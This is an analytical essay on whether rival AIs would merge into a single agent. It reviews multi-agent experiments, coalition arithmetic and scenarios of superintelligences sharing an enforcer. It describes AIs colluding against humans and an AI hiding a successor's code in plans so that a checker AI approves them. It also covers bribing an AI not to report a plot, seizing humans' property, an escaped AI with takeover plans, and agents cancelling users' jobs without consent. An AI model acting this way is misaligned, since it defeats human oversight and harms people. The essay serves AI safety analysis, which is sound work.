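Engineers can blend what they have trained networks to do without measuring any utilities. The method in *Rewarded soups* (2023) begins with several copies of one pretrained network. Engineers train each copy further on a different reward, which is a score that training pushes the network to raise. They then average the parameters of the copies:

*merged network = λ × (network A) + (1 − λ) × (network B)*

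If λ is 0.6, every parameter of the merged network lies 60 percent of the way from its value in B to its value in A. By changing λ, the engineers get a range of compromises without more training. In the original experiments, this method efficiently found compromises that were Pareto optimal or close to it.

The formula resembles Dai's proposed weighted sum, but it averages parameters, and a network with the average of two networks' parameters won't necessarily pursue the average of their goals. Suppose two tiny networks each sort clips from tacks using two internal units. In the first network, unit 1 responds to clips and unit 2 to tacks, while in the second the roles are reversed. Both sort perfectly. When their parameters are averaged, each unit responds to both clips and tacks at half strength, so the merged network can't tell them apart.

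Copies of one pretrained network usually avoid this problem because they start with the same internal arrangement. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging separately pretrained networks gave close to random performance on standard tests. Averaging worked well when the networks had continued training from a common starting point.

Mixing two models doesn't always combine their strengths, even when one was trained from the other. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes mixing a model with a version of itself that had learned to judge pictures as people do. No mixture judged pictures better than the trained version, and mixing didn't restore the visual understanding that the training had damaged. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), averaging a model equally with its parent recovered 41 percent of a lost ability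 to answer questions about a text. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, recovered 84 percent.

Averaging networks can work even when their objectives conflict. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes mixing a network that favoured hostile scenarios with one that favoured realistic ones. The mixtures scored better than a straight-line average of the two networks' scores. But both networks had been trained on combinations of the two rewards so that mixing would work, so each already contained some of the compromise.

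In all these cases, humans chose the rewards and the mixture, and the networks did not negotiate. Rival AIs that did not start from the same network would probably have to train a successor. They could do this by distillation, which would train the successor to imitate their answers, but it may not share their goals.

### One agent for several people

A single agent can also serve several people without any change to its parameters, if it receives all their requests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this arrangement with a team that had one agent per user. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers tried to get fixes into a software release before a deadline, patients urgently needed appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranged meals and trips. The users' requests competed but left room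 for useful compromises.

The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without another patient losing out.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
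|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the meal and trip tasks, one user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured these requests about twice as often as a team did.

Many of the failures look more like Hanson's two ambulance crews than like a conflict of values. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. In the meal and trip tasks, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent could see the message only about half to two-thirds of the time. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other and had to rely on the shared calendar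 and patient notes.

The single agent served everyone and received everyone's request directly, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from combining the users' goals and how much came from putting all the information in one place.

The remedies suggest that poor information and procedure explain much of the teams' shortfall. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients on the same day, act on what they heard from other callers and finish booking before ending a call, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5 to 95.3. The single agent scored 84.3, though it might have improved with the same instructions. In the computing-budget task, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent once a leader ranked jobs by value. Because each user kept a separate agent, this arrangement looks more like a shared enforcer than a merger, and it provided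 the whole benefit of combining.

A good result for the group can still be bad for some members. In one scenario, users wanted 288 million tokens' worth of computing (a token is a short piece of text) but had a budget of 100 million, so about two-thirds of the work had to go undone. A user with unimportant jobs might have preferred an agent who would argue for those jobs. The GPT and Qwen teams stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and the runs where this happened usually scored higher. Opus 5 agents never did this and spread the benefits more evenly among users.

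The researchers assigned the arrangement in these scenarios, so the users never decided whether to give up their own agents. The agents also had no stake beyond their users' requests. The study is good evidence that separate agents can waste a lot even when nobody wants conflict, but it doesn't show that the agents would recognize the waste and agree to be replaced.

### Can models judge a rival by its code?

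The theory of program equilibrium describes what ideal programs could achieve by reading each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the programs' descriptive names, and 84 percent of the time after they scrambled every name in the code.

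An error rate of one in eight is impressive for a language model reading unfamiliar code, but it would be alarming for an AI about to give away everything it owns. The programs were also short pieces of ordinary code, which are far easier to read than a network's parameters.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each new round, both sides could see the program their opponent had used in the last one. The researchers told some copies to score as highly as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, but didn't score much better than them.

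The programs did most of their direct inspection of rival code in the first round. After that, the models relied mainly on what their opponents had done before. That is sensible in a repeated game, but AIs would hand over their resources only once in a merger, so they would have no earlier handovers to learn from.

In simulated evolution, where the more successful types spread, the results depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximizers drove out both.

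*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. Each was a short document, such as a promise to share with anybody who would share in return. Claude Opus 4.6 read two documents at a time and decided whether the first strategy would split a sum of money with the second or keep all of it. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share back came first, and the strategy of always keeping the money came last.

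Glass had a good reason to give up on code. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. But in his own game, the judge carries out each document as written, so no player can promise to share and then keep the money. Rival AIs can't assume that their agreements will be carried out this way, and most of the difficulty of a merger lies in ensuring that they are.

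Even complete honesty about strategies doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists 21 stable outcomes for players choosing among eight fully visible programs. In 16 of them, both players always cooperate, and in four they never do.

### Offering the choice to merge

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains the closest thing so far to an offer of a merger. The researchers told six models to earn as many points as possible for themselves in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. With no help, the models gained only 7 percent of what full cooperation would have added.

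In one version, each model could propose a mediator, a published plan for playing on behalf of anyone who delegated to it. The models voted on the proposals, then each decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Like Dai's fallback clause, this protects a player who delegates when the other doesn't. With mediators, the models captured about 70 percent of the possible gain.

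In another version, the models could propose contracts that made players pay each other for particular moves, and they captured 80 percent. So trading with enforced payments did at least as well as handing over the decision. In theory, both methods can support full cooperation, and both came very close to it by the end of a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

Delegating to a mediator is still a much smaller step than merging into a successor. The mediator played one game, everyone could trust it to follow its published plan, and the models that delegated to it kept their own goals and points. No model had to disappear. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) suggests that this last difference could matter. Five language-model agents ran a shared fishery, wrote binding laws as short programs and voted on them. When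 the fishery could no longer support everyone, they readily drafted laws that would remove some members to save the rest, but almost never passed them. Alexander's paperclip AI, by contrast, would have voted for its own removal if that meant more paperclips. The researchers could change how willing the agents were to make such sacrifices, so the agents' reluctance may come more from their training than from a general trait of AIs.

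A better experiment would let the same agents fight, trade or merge. Two of them could have the goals of the Astronomer and the Forester. A good trade and a merger would serve those two equally well, so the experimenters would have to impose a fee on trading. They could raise it step by step to see when, if ever, the agents preferred to merge.

For the merger to be real within the experiment, both agents would have to design the successor, transfer everything to it and shut down, leaving it to play the remaining rounds alone. In some runs, the experimenters could let one agent secretly bias the design in its own favor. If the other agent handed over its resources as often in those runs as in the rest, it wouldn't be checking the design properly. Pairing a strong model with a weak one would test Gatlen's worry that the weaker side can't detect a trick.

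The agents should also get their goals from training, and the experimenters should first confirm that the agents will work for those goals, because they might not fight over a preference like the ones Zhou and Ackerman measured. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes a way to assess whether a group of agents behaves like one agent with one goal. This would help in studying Dai's other kind of merger, in which the AIs adopt a common utility function but remain on separate machines.

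A few dozen runs with present models couldn't establish what superintelligences would do. But if agents could reliably inspect a successor and still gave up a lot to keep trading, that would be the first experimental evidence against Dai's prediction.

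## Would mergers continue until one agent is left?

If two of ten rival AIs merge, nine are left. Dai went from two AIs to a whole society in one sentence, but a society would become one agent only if the AIs kept merging or all joined a single deal. The reasons that persuade the first two AIs to merge may not persuade the last two.

### What pulls AIs into further mergers

Each merger removes fewer potential conflicts between pairs of agents than the one before. The first merger among ten AIs removes nine, the next removes eight, and the last removes only one. But that last conflict may also be the most harmful, because each side controls a large part of the world and can point all its weapons at the other. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems a singleton could solve, along with a race to colonize space that would waste resources everyone could have shared. Two rivals are enough for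 either race, so going from ten AIs to two may help less than it seems.

Mergers are also hard to reverse, because the original AIs have shut down and their successor has no reason to bring them back. If AIs sometimes merge and never split, their number can only fall unless somebody builds new ones. While several powers remain, any of them could build one, but a singleton could forbid it. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every challenge from within.

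He also warned that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because no healthier neighbour can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants. This is a good reason for humans to fear the last merger, but a weaker reason for the AIs to avoid it. If the thumbtack AI hands everything to a flawed successor, it loses its tacks whether or not eight agents with other goals survive elsewhere.

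In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how a world with several superintelligent powers could still end up with one. A second technological breakthrough, such as a much better kind of self-improving AI, might give a decisive advantage to whichever power made it first. Research would by then run at machine speed, so a lead of a few days could be enough, unless spying spread the discovery just as quickly.

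Two blocs that expect such a breakthrough have a reason to merge before it happens. If each has an even chance of winning the race, and the race uses up a fifth of everything they own, each can expect to get 40 percent of the total on average by racing and 50 percent by merging on equal terms. But a bloc that privately thinks it's ahead will want more than 50 percent, and the two will be back to bluffing about their strength.

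### Three AIs and the trouble with pairs

A third party makes bargaining harder because any two can combine against the other. In a made-up example, A, B and C have strengths of 40, 30 and 30 and are competing for a prize worth 100. In an all-out conflict, each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. The squares are 1,600, 900 and 900, so A's chance is 1,600 out of 3,400, or 47 percent.

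| Arrangement | Chances of winning |
|---|---|
| All separate | A 47%, B 26.5%, C 26.5% |
| B and C merge | A 31%, B and C 69% |
| A and B merge | A and B 84%, C 16% |

If B and C merge, each has a claim to about 35 percent instead of 26.5, while A's chance falls by a third. C does even worse if A and B merge without it, and so does B if A and C merge. So even an AI that would rather stay independent may join a merger to avoid being left out of one.

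All three could merge at once, avoid the conflict and divide the whole 100. But they would need a division that no pair would reject in favor of merging and fighting the third. Suppose a conflict would destroy 10 percent of the prize. A and B could then merge, fight C and expect about 76 between them. A and C could expect the same from fighting B, and B and C could expect about 62 from fighting A.

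Under a division of 40, 30 and 30, A and B get 70 together, but they could get more by leaving and taking 43 and 33. C would then expect 14, so it could offer B 34 to join it instead and keep 28. A, now facing a merged rival, could offer C 31 and keep 45. B would then be left out and could make an offer of its own.

No other division would prevent this. To hold the union together, A and B must get at least 76 between them, A and C at least 76, and B and C at least 62, which adds up to 214. But each party belongs to two of the pairs, so adding up what the pairs actually get counts every share twice and always gives 200.

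Economists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and acting for itself. With a 10 percent loss from conflict, the core is empty. If conflict destroyed nothing, the three pairs could expect about 238 in total, so with a cost of *c* they can expect

238 × (1 − *c*)

This total falls to 200 when *c* is about 16 percent. If *c* is lower, then for any three-way division, some pair could get more by leaving. If *c* is higher, a stable union of all three exists. At 20 percent, for example, the pairs could get about 68, 68 and 55 by leaving, while a division of 40, 30 and 30 gives them 70, 70 and 60. A also has no reason to leave alone, because it could expect about 38 from a three-way fight, less than the 40 it gets in the union.

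A might still ask for 47, its chance of winning when everyone was separate. But B and C would then have 53 between them, and they could get 55 by leaving. A has to accept less than 45 for the union to hold. Scott Alexander's rule of sharing in proportion to the odds of victory can therefore fail as soon as a third party joins the negotiations.

### How much depends on the formula

Joining forces is so advantageous because the formula squares each side's strength. If each side's chance were proportional to its strength alone, A and B would have a 70 percent chance together, the sum of their separate chances. A division of 40, 30 and 30 would then be stable even if conflict destroyed nothing. If the formula cubed strengths instead, a stable division would exist only if conflict destroyed at least about 24 percent of the prize. Nobody knows which formula, if any, describes a conflict between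 superintelligences.

The example also requires a pair that leaves the three-way talks to fight the outsider, but more realistically the pair might settle. Suppose A and B merge when a conflict with C would destroy 10. They expect 76 from fighting, and C expects 14. If they merge with C instead and split the saved 10 evenly, they get 81 and C gets 19. The prospect of this later deal makes leaving the talks more attractive. If every pair expects to settle on such terms, a stable three-way division requires conflict to destroy much more, about 43 percent of the prize.

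So even with an empty core, the AIs may still reach a singleton in two steps, and the order of the mergers determines how much each one gets. If A and B merge first, C ends up with 19. If B and C merge first, A ends up with only 33, despite being the strongest. Since nobody can undo a completed merger, the pair that merges first keeps its advantage.

This rewards haste, because if two AIs spend an extra month inspecting their successor, the third has an extra month to make one of them a better offer. The AIs may therefore verify least carefully when a mistake would make them lose everything.

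### Blocking a rival's merger

The outsider, A, may try to stop B and C from merging. If conflict destroys 10 percent of what is at stake, A expects about 42 from a three-way war. Once B and C have merged, A can expect only 33, even if it settles peacefully. So A has a reason to attack while they are still negotiating, as long as they can't yet fight as one. If B and C would unite as soon as A attacked, A would expect only 28 from attacking and would do better to wait.

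A could also try sabotage. B and C need to trust the machine they are building, so A could stop the merger without destroying the machine. Forged evidence of a hidden loyalty in its design might be enough to end their cooperation, and forging evidence takes far fewer resources than a war. B and C might keep the negotiations secret to guard against this, but secrecy would also make it harder to involve an outside inspector.

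The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how one superintelligence might defeat the others. In their simplest model, the leader succeeds if it can prepare its attack before the next AI has caught up and prepared a defence:

*attack time < lag + defence time*

In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the second AI is 51 units behind the leader. The leader therefore strikes one unit before the defence is ready. If both AIs had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer, the defence would be ready after 126 units, before the attack at 150.

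Attacking becomes less attractive when there are more AIs. The attacker has to defeat every one of them while dividing its resources among the attacks, and an AI it hasn't detected may be further ahead. A failed attack may also bring sanctions from everyone else.

Mergers remove these protections one by one. Ten AIs might merge by agreement until two are left, and one of those might then conquer the other and leave it with no share. An AI should consider this risk when two of its neighbours might merge early on, even if the merger doesn't seem to be directed at anyone.

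Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their models that the AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining. They suggest that an outcome with several superintelligences would be more likely if a leader had enough to gain from trade to keep a bargain. That is right if the bargain is to leave each other alone, but a bargain to merge has the opposite effect. A world where AIs keep their promises could therefore end up with one agent or many, depending on what they promise.

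### The missing referee

Dai thought that minds that merge by rewriting themselves might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check that both had really changed.

The contest formula suggests that mergers could stop even earlier, because a referee may not want the merger to succeed. With ten equal blocs, each has a 10 percent chance of winning a general conflict. If two of them merge, their joint chance rises from 20 to 33 percent, and each of the other eight falls to about 8.3 percent. The pair gains about 13 points and the referee, one of those eight, loses less than 2, so the pair can compensate the referee and keep most of the gain. The other seven bear the rest of the loss.

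If two of three equal blocs merge, their combined chance rises from 67 to 80 percent, and the third bloc's chance falls from 33 to 20. The third bloc is the only possible referee, and the pair would have to give up its entire gain in the odds to compensate it. Unless the merger also brought large savings of another kind, the third bloc would do better to refuse to referee, or to agree and then lie about what it found. Minds that depend on a referee might therefore stop merging when three are left.

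AIs that can build a successor together don't face this limit, since each does its own checking. The last two blocs could also try to build a neutral inspector. An inspector needs a much simpler goal than a compromise agent, so they might succeed even if neither would trust a full successor. But the inspector would have to examine two enormous minds that might both be trying to fool it.

### Does each merger get harder?

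The successor also becomes more complicated with each merger. Critch's theorem requires a merged agent to keep each maker's beliefs tied to that maker's values, so after nine mergers the last agent carries ten sets of beliefs and values. A superintelligence could easily remember that many, but checking the result may be harder, because by the time the last two agents meet, each is already a compromise that the other didn't help to design, and each may contain mistakes from earlier mergers.

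Even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated mergers. If each merger has a 95 percent chance of producing the successor its makers agreed on, the chance that nine in a row all succeed is only 63 percent. A single deal among all ten AIs would need only one successor, but all ten would have to bargain over its design, and each would have an opportunity to tamper with it.

AIs might therefore reach a point where the expected losses from another merger exceed the savings. If merging the last two blocs would save them 5 percent of their resources, but each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the successor would betray it completely, they should stay apart. This limit may be temporary, because better inspection could reduce the risk of betrayal and the blocs can reconsider every year.

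### Sharing an enforcer without sharing a goal

The AIs could also stop merging because they have found another way to keep the peace. For example, they could build a shared enforcer, which can end the fighting while they continue to want different things. The difference between sharing an enforcer and merging matters most when something happens that nobody planned for.

Suppose the Astronomer owns a desert with room for 10 telescopes, and the Forester owns a valley with 10 square miles of trees. They then discover a plateau that has room for 100 telescopes but where trees can't grow. A merged agent that values one telescope as much as one square mile of forest will fill the plateau with telescopes. There will then be 110 telescopes and still only 10 square miles of forest, so the discovery does nothing for the Forester's goal.

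If a shared enforcer upholds a rule that new land belongs equally to both, the Forester owns half of the plateau. It can't grow anything there, but its half is worth 50 telescopes to the Astronomer, who could offer the whole desert in exchange. They would end up with 100 telescopes and 12 square miles of forest. Neither outcome wastes anything. Because the enforcer protects the Forester's property, the Forester can bargain for a share of good luck. But the two AIs would have to keep bargaining, and the Astronomer might hold out for a better deal.

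An enforcer is also easier to specify, because it needs only rules about who owns what and what counts as an attack, not a complete account of anybody's values. But it must be strong enough to defeat each of its makers, so if it has the wrong goal, they are as helpless as they would be under a flawed successor.

### The 50/25/25 deal

The AI Futures Project's scenario from early 2026 describes such an arrangement in some detail. Three AIs divide up outer space. Deep-2, a Chinese AI, gets 50 percent. Agent-4, which has escaped from an American company, gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets the other 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

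Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership. Together they get three-quarters of space, even though they would probably lose a war against Elara-3 and the United States. Elara-3 accepts this because it hates the death and destruction a war would bring and prefers a smaller, certain share to the risk of losing everything. As in Fearon's model, the shares depend both on who would win a war and on how much each side minds fighting, and the side that minds more gets a worse deal.

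Consensus-1, the shared enforcer they design, doesn't replace any of them. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which must be unable to run anything else. Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the parties rely on cruder measures that are easy to inspect. They shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. Even after Consensus-1 is running, the AIs aren't completely sure that its goals include their deal.

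The scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours won't rob them. The comparison is apt, but people can vote a government out or bring it down with a general strike, while Consensus-1 controls most of the chips its makers would need to resist it.

Its author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it upheld the interests of many countries, but both ran into problems. He says he borrowed the idea from AI 2027 and doesn't know whether he needed it because of something interesting about the world or because he lacked imagination. He thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. So the scenario is useful for seeing what an enforcer might require, but it gives very little evidence about whether AIs would prefer an enforcer to a merger.

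### Is that still a plural order?

The three AIs still have separate goals after the deal, and each has its own territory. But an enforcer that nobody can resist is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the order is no longer plural if Consensus-1 can defeat all three even when they act together.

The order became a singleton gradually, as the new chips replaced the old ones, so it would be hard to give an exact date. While the treaty still depended on inspectors and cut cables, Deep-2 and Agent-4 remained ready to return to their takeover plans, and the United States could also have withdrawn.

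Consensus-1 might also not remain the only power. It would have to police three AIs spread across space, where a message may take years to arrive. If one of them could build up an army in a distant star system before Consensus-1 heard about it, there would again be more than one power.

The case is harder if the three AIs can rewrite Consensus-1 whenever they all agree. The highest authority would then be something like a three-member council, with Consensus-1 as its police force. Bostrom allows a singleton's inhabitants to decide its actions, so this arrangement could still count as a singleton, provided that no member can defy a decision and defend itself. If one can, the AIs have only a treaty between independent powers.

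The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses a stricter definition, under which humanity is a singleton only if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Three AIs that respect their borders and otherwise ignore one another hardly meet that definition. Whether the scenario ends with a singleton therefore depends partly on the definition, but either way, no single AI that lost a dispute could safely defy the enforcer.

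*Superintelligence* also considers how a singleton might form by treaty. Bostrom says the powers could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best overall pace, have time to vet new AI designs, and enforce common rules such as a minimum standard of living. The difficulty is ensuring that everyone complies. The parties could gain all these benefits without adopting the same goal, so his treaty route is much closer to a shared enforcer than to Dai's merger.

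Once an enforcer exists, it could act as the referee that Dai's last two blocs lacked. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could merge under its supervision without either worrying that the other would cheat. But they would have less reason to merge, because the enforcer would already have removed the danger of war and the need for allies. The only remaining reason would be to avoid the costs of trading, which might be small enough to tolerate.

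### Getting to one through ordinary business

The number of independent AIs could also fall without any treaty or merger of goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai listed several advantages of size. A large company spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and some products become more useful as more people use them. When two monopolies combine, they can stop overcharging each other.

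A standard textbook calculation shows how that last saving works. One company is the only maker of an engine that costs nothing to produce, and another is the only maker of the car it goes into. At a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* cars. The engine maker does best by charging 50 per engine, and the car maker then does best by charging 75 for the car. They sell 25 cars and earn 1,875 between them. If they merged, they would charge 50 per car, sell 50 cars and earn 2,500, so customers would pay less and the owners would earn more.

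Human companies often miss such gains because bigger firms are harder to run. Dai expected loyal AI workers to remove this difficulty. Looking only at efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. He also thought some governments might foresee this, nationalize everything productive and put it under a single AI. Their countries would outcompete any that refused and had no other advantage. This could leave a handful of national AIs, which would still have to decide whether to fight, trade or merge.

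*What fully automated firms will look like* describes a fully automated company as something that would look like a unified intelligence from the outside. Copies of the same AI would fill every role, and whatever one copy learned could spread through the whole company without losing any detail. This sharing would reduce the need for reports to head office in a way that loyalty alone does not.

Dai suggested in 2019 that an AI could also sell coordination to many separate firms, without anyone having to buy or nationalize them. For example, a dozen shipping companies could each rent copies of one AI to plan their routes. The copies could arrange for the companies to share cargo space and avoid sending half-empty ships to the same port. Every company that joined would make the service more useful to the next one. In time, one AI could be making most of the industry's decisions while all twelve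 companies still had their own owners, an arrangement that a competition authority would probably call a cartel.

The arrangement works only if the copies trust one another. Copies that are completely faithful to their clients have the same conflicts of interest as twelve human managers, although they may be better at making agreements. If the copies are instead more loyal to one another than to their clients, they can coordinate easily, but the shipping companies have given control of their industry to somebody else.

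In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman described a similar tendency in emulations, which are software copies of human brains. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups might help solve global coordination problems, but they could also override human values.

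Hanson was not convinced. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to dealings within a group of copies would then be easy compared with making all the copies share the same values. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

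The comparison of costs may come out differently for AIs. Copies of a person start with that person's selfishness, but a developer might be able to train an AI without any. Hanson's point about size still applies, though. Even if companies grow, it doesn't follow that they will grow until only one remains. Easier coordination helps large firms expand, but it also helps small firms trade with each other.

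Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) raise a more general objection in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They look instead to the major transitions of evolution. But it isn't clear that this history favours lasting independence, since most of the cells that combined into animals lost the ability to live alone.

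Growth through business can also push AIs towards the kind of merger Dai described in 2008. An AI that loses its customers gets no weight in its competitor's goals, so it would do better to negotiate while it still has something to offer. If it expects its share of the world's resources to fall from 30 percent to 5 percent, it should accept a weight that secures it 20 percent. Its competitor can get more by waiting, so it has little reason to agree unless the shrinking AI can still do enough damage to outweigh that gain.

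## Where humans stand when AIs merge

Humans could end up in the position of that shrinking AI. They control most of the world's resources now, but their share would shrink as far more capable AIs took control of more, and a merger would make the final shares very hard to change. What humans keep would depend on the AIs' reasons for leaving them anything.

### Living under the same law

Hanson thought that humans could be safe among AIs with very different goals if both lived under the same law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he reports that most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing a new country to live in. You would want to prosper there and be safe from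 theft and violence, he argued, and you wouldn't look for a country full of sickly, stupid people or pick one from a survey of its inhabitants' values.

Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. They will have few skills to sell, so they will live on what they own and mostly need the robots to respect property. He expected this arrangement to work if the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves. The economy would be so rich that even a small part of its wealth would pay for a comfortable life.

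In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answered the objection that robots could just take humans' property. He replied that any large group could already rob a small one. Everyone else could rob today's retirees, for example. But such a robbery is hard to organize, and the first one makes the next easier, so each robber has to worry about being robbed next. Victims who live among the robbers will also hear about the plan early, and can retaliate or suggest robbing someone else. Hanson had written in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against segregating uploaded human minds or treating them as property.

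Suppose that ten AIs own 9 units of wealth each and humans own 10 units between them. If the AIs seize the humans' wealth, each gains 1 unit and spends 0.2 on the operation, which leaves it with 9.8. But if the seizure also creates a 10 percent chance that the others will later rob it of everything, it can expect only about 8.8. Each AI started with 9, so it does better to leave the humans alone.

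A merger removes this fear. The merged agent owns 90 units and can take the last 10 at a loss of 2, with no neighbour left to rob it afterwards. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai doubted shared law for this reason. He thought that trying to preserve human legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile, and that even a comfortable retirement for humans would probably waste most of what the universe could offer.

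AIs might be able to rob humans safely without merging. They could rewrite their own code so that, after this one seizure, none of them could turn on another. They might also have less to fear from the precedent than human robbers do. A reader of Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* pointed out that robots could use the obvious line between humans and robots to tell who is on their side. If every AI understands that the rule was "rob only humans", the first robbery gives them little reason to expect that an AI will be next.

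There is a better reason for separate AIs to protect the weak. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it will be weak itself one day, so it may want a rule against robbing the obsolete. A merged agent that decides which AIs anyone may build has much less need for such a rule.

Hanson can reply that mergers may be slow or incomplete. As long as two independent AIs remain, they may need rules, and humans could benefit from those rules, but only if the AIs rely on the same ones humans do. Suppose the Astronomer and the Forester record their land in the same registry as human farmers. Cancelling the farmers' titles would then make the AIs' titles less secure. If the AIs instead settle their borders in a private treaty, they can cancel every human title without endangering their own claims.

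Slow mergers also protect humans only until they are complete, and humans want a very long retirement. If the chance of a final merger were 1 percent a year, the AIs would have only a 37 percent chance of still being separate after a century. One of Hanson's readers argued that the law must therefore prevent the concentration of power. This would make Hanson's proposal more demanding, because the AIs would have to obey a law against mergers even if they all wanted to merge.

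### Left out of the deal

Kokotajlo thought colonial history showed the danger of relying on the AIs' laws. In the 2019 discussion of Dai's post, he imagined a Native American who followed Hanson's advice and expected his people to be safe if they registered as a nation, signed treaties and relied on the balance of power among the Europeans. The man would have been disastrously wrong. If rival AIs agree to divide what humans own, as the European powers divided Africa, humans could lose everything even without a merger.

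Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected that in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals, the superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humans. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in agreements that depend on reading it.

He gave an example in which humans try to play two AIs against each other. One AI secretly wants staples and designs microscopic machines for the humans. The other secretly wants paperclips and checks the designs. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, written so that the checker can see that the superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker approves the plans, and the humans unknowingly build a compromise agent because they can't see what the checker saw.

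This depends on whether the checker can read the hidden code well enough to trust it. If the designer is much better at writing such code, the checker faces Gatlen's used-car problem and may prefer to report the plot. People normally make deals without reading each other's minds. They buy from companies whose inner workings they know nothing about, and rely on courts and on the company wanting their business again. But these safeguards fail when one side can take everything in a single step, so Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a merger than for everyday trade.

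Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* uses a story to show how the AIs' faster negotiations could shut humans out. A pre-industrial tribesman tries to profit from the rivalry between two industrial nations by offering to help one trap the other. The first nation's diplomats find the offer attractive, but they meet the other nation's diplomats far more often than him. They hint at his offer to score a point in an unrelated argument, and the other side works out his plan and makes a better offer. The nations hate each other more than they dislike his tribe, but they still end up conspiring against it.

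Humans who offer an AI a reward for reporting another AI would be in the tribesman's position. The other AI can offer a few star systems in return for silence and raise its offer many times before the humans make a counteroffer. Any AI could bring the humans into the negotiations by teaching them how to specify their values and check a successor. Ruthenis saw no reason for an AI to do this, because adding a party would shrink the others' shares, and humans couldn't tell whether what they were taught was true.

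One of Ruthenis's readers thought that ordinary engineering would prevent most of this. An AI could check a hospital patient's treatment plan, forget it milliseconds later, and then check whether a building was safe. It wouldn't know who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching. Such an AI could hardly take part in a long conspiracy. But an AI that runs a factory has to remember what it did yesterday, so this approach protects humans only while they are willing to limit AIs to short, separate jobs.

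### Testing the colonial comparison

Another reader objected to Ruthenis's history. The reader wrote that European powers competed to colonize the world and cooperated very little, and that many tribes sided with one power against another. Some tribes did much better than others, as the Cherokee did compared with the Pequot and the Susquehannock, and the choice of allies seems to have mattered. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized had ended up better off for playing the two sides against each other. The reader had claimed only that outcomes varied a lot, which could be true even if nearly everyone lost. Still, the variation suggests that weaker groups have some choices when stronger powers compete, and that a merger would remove those choices.

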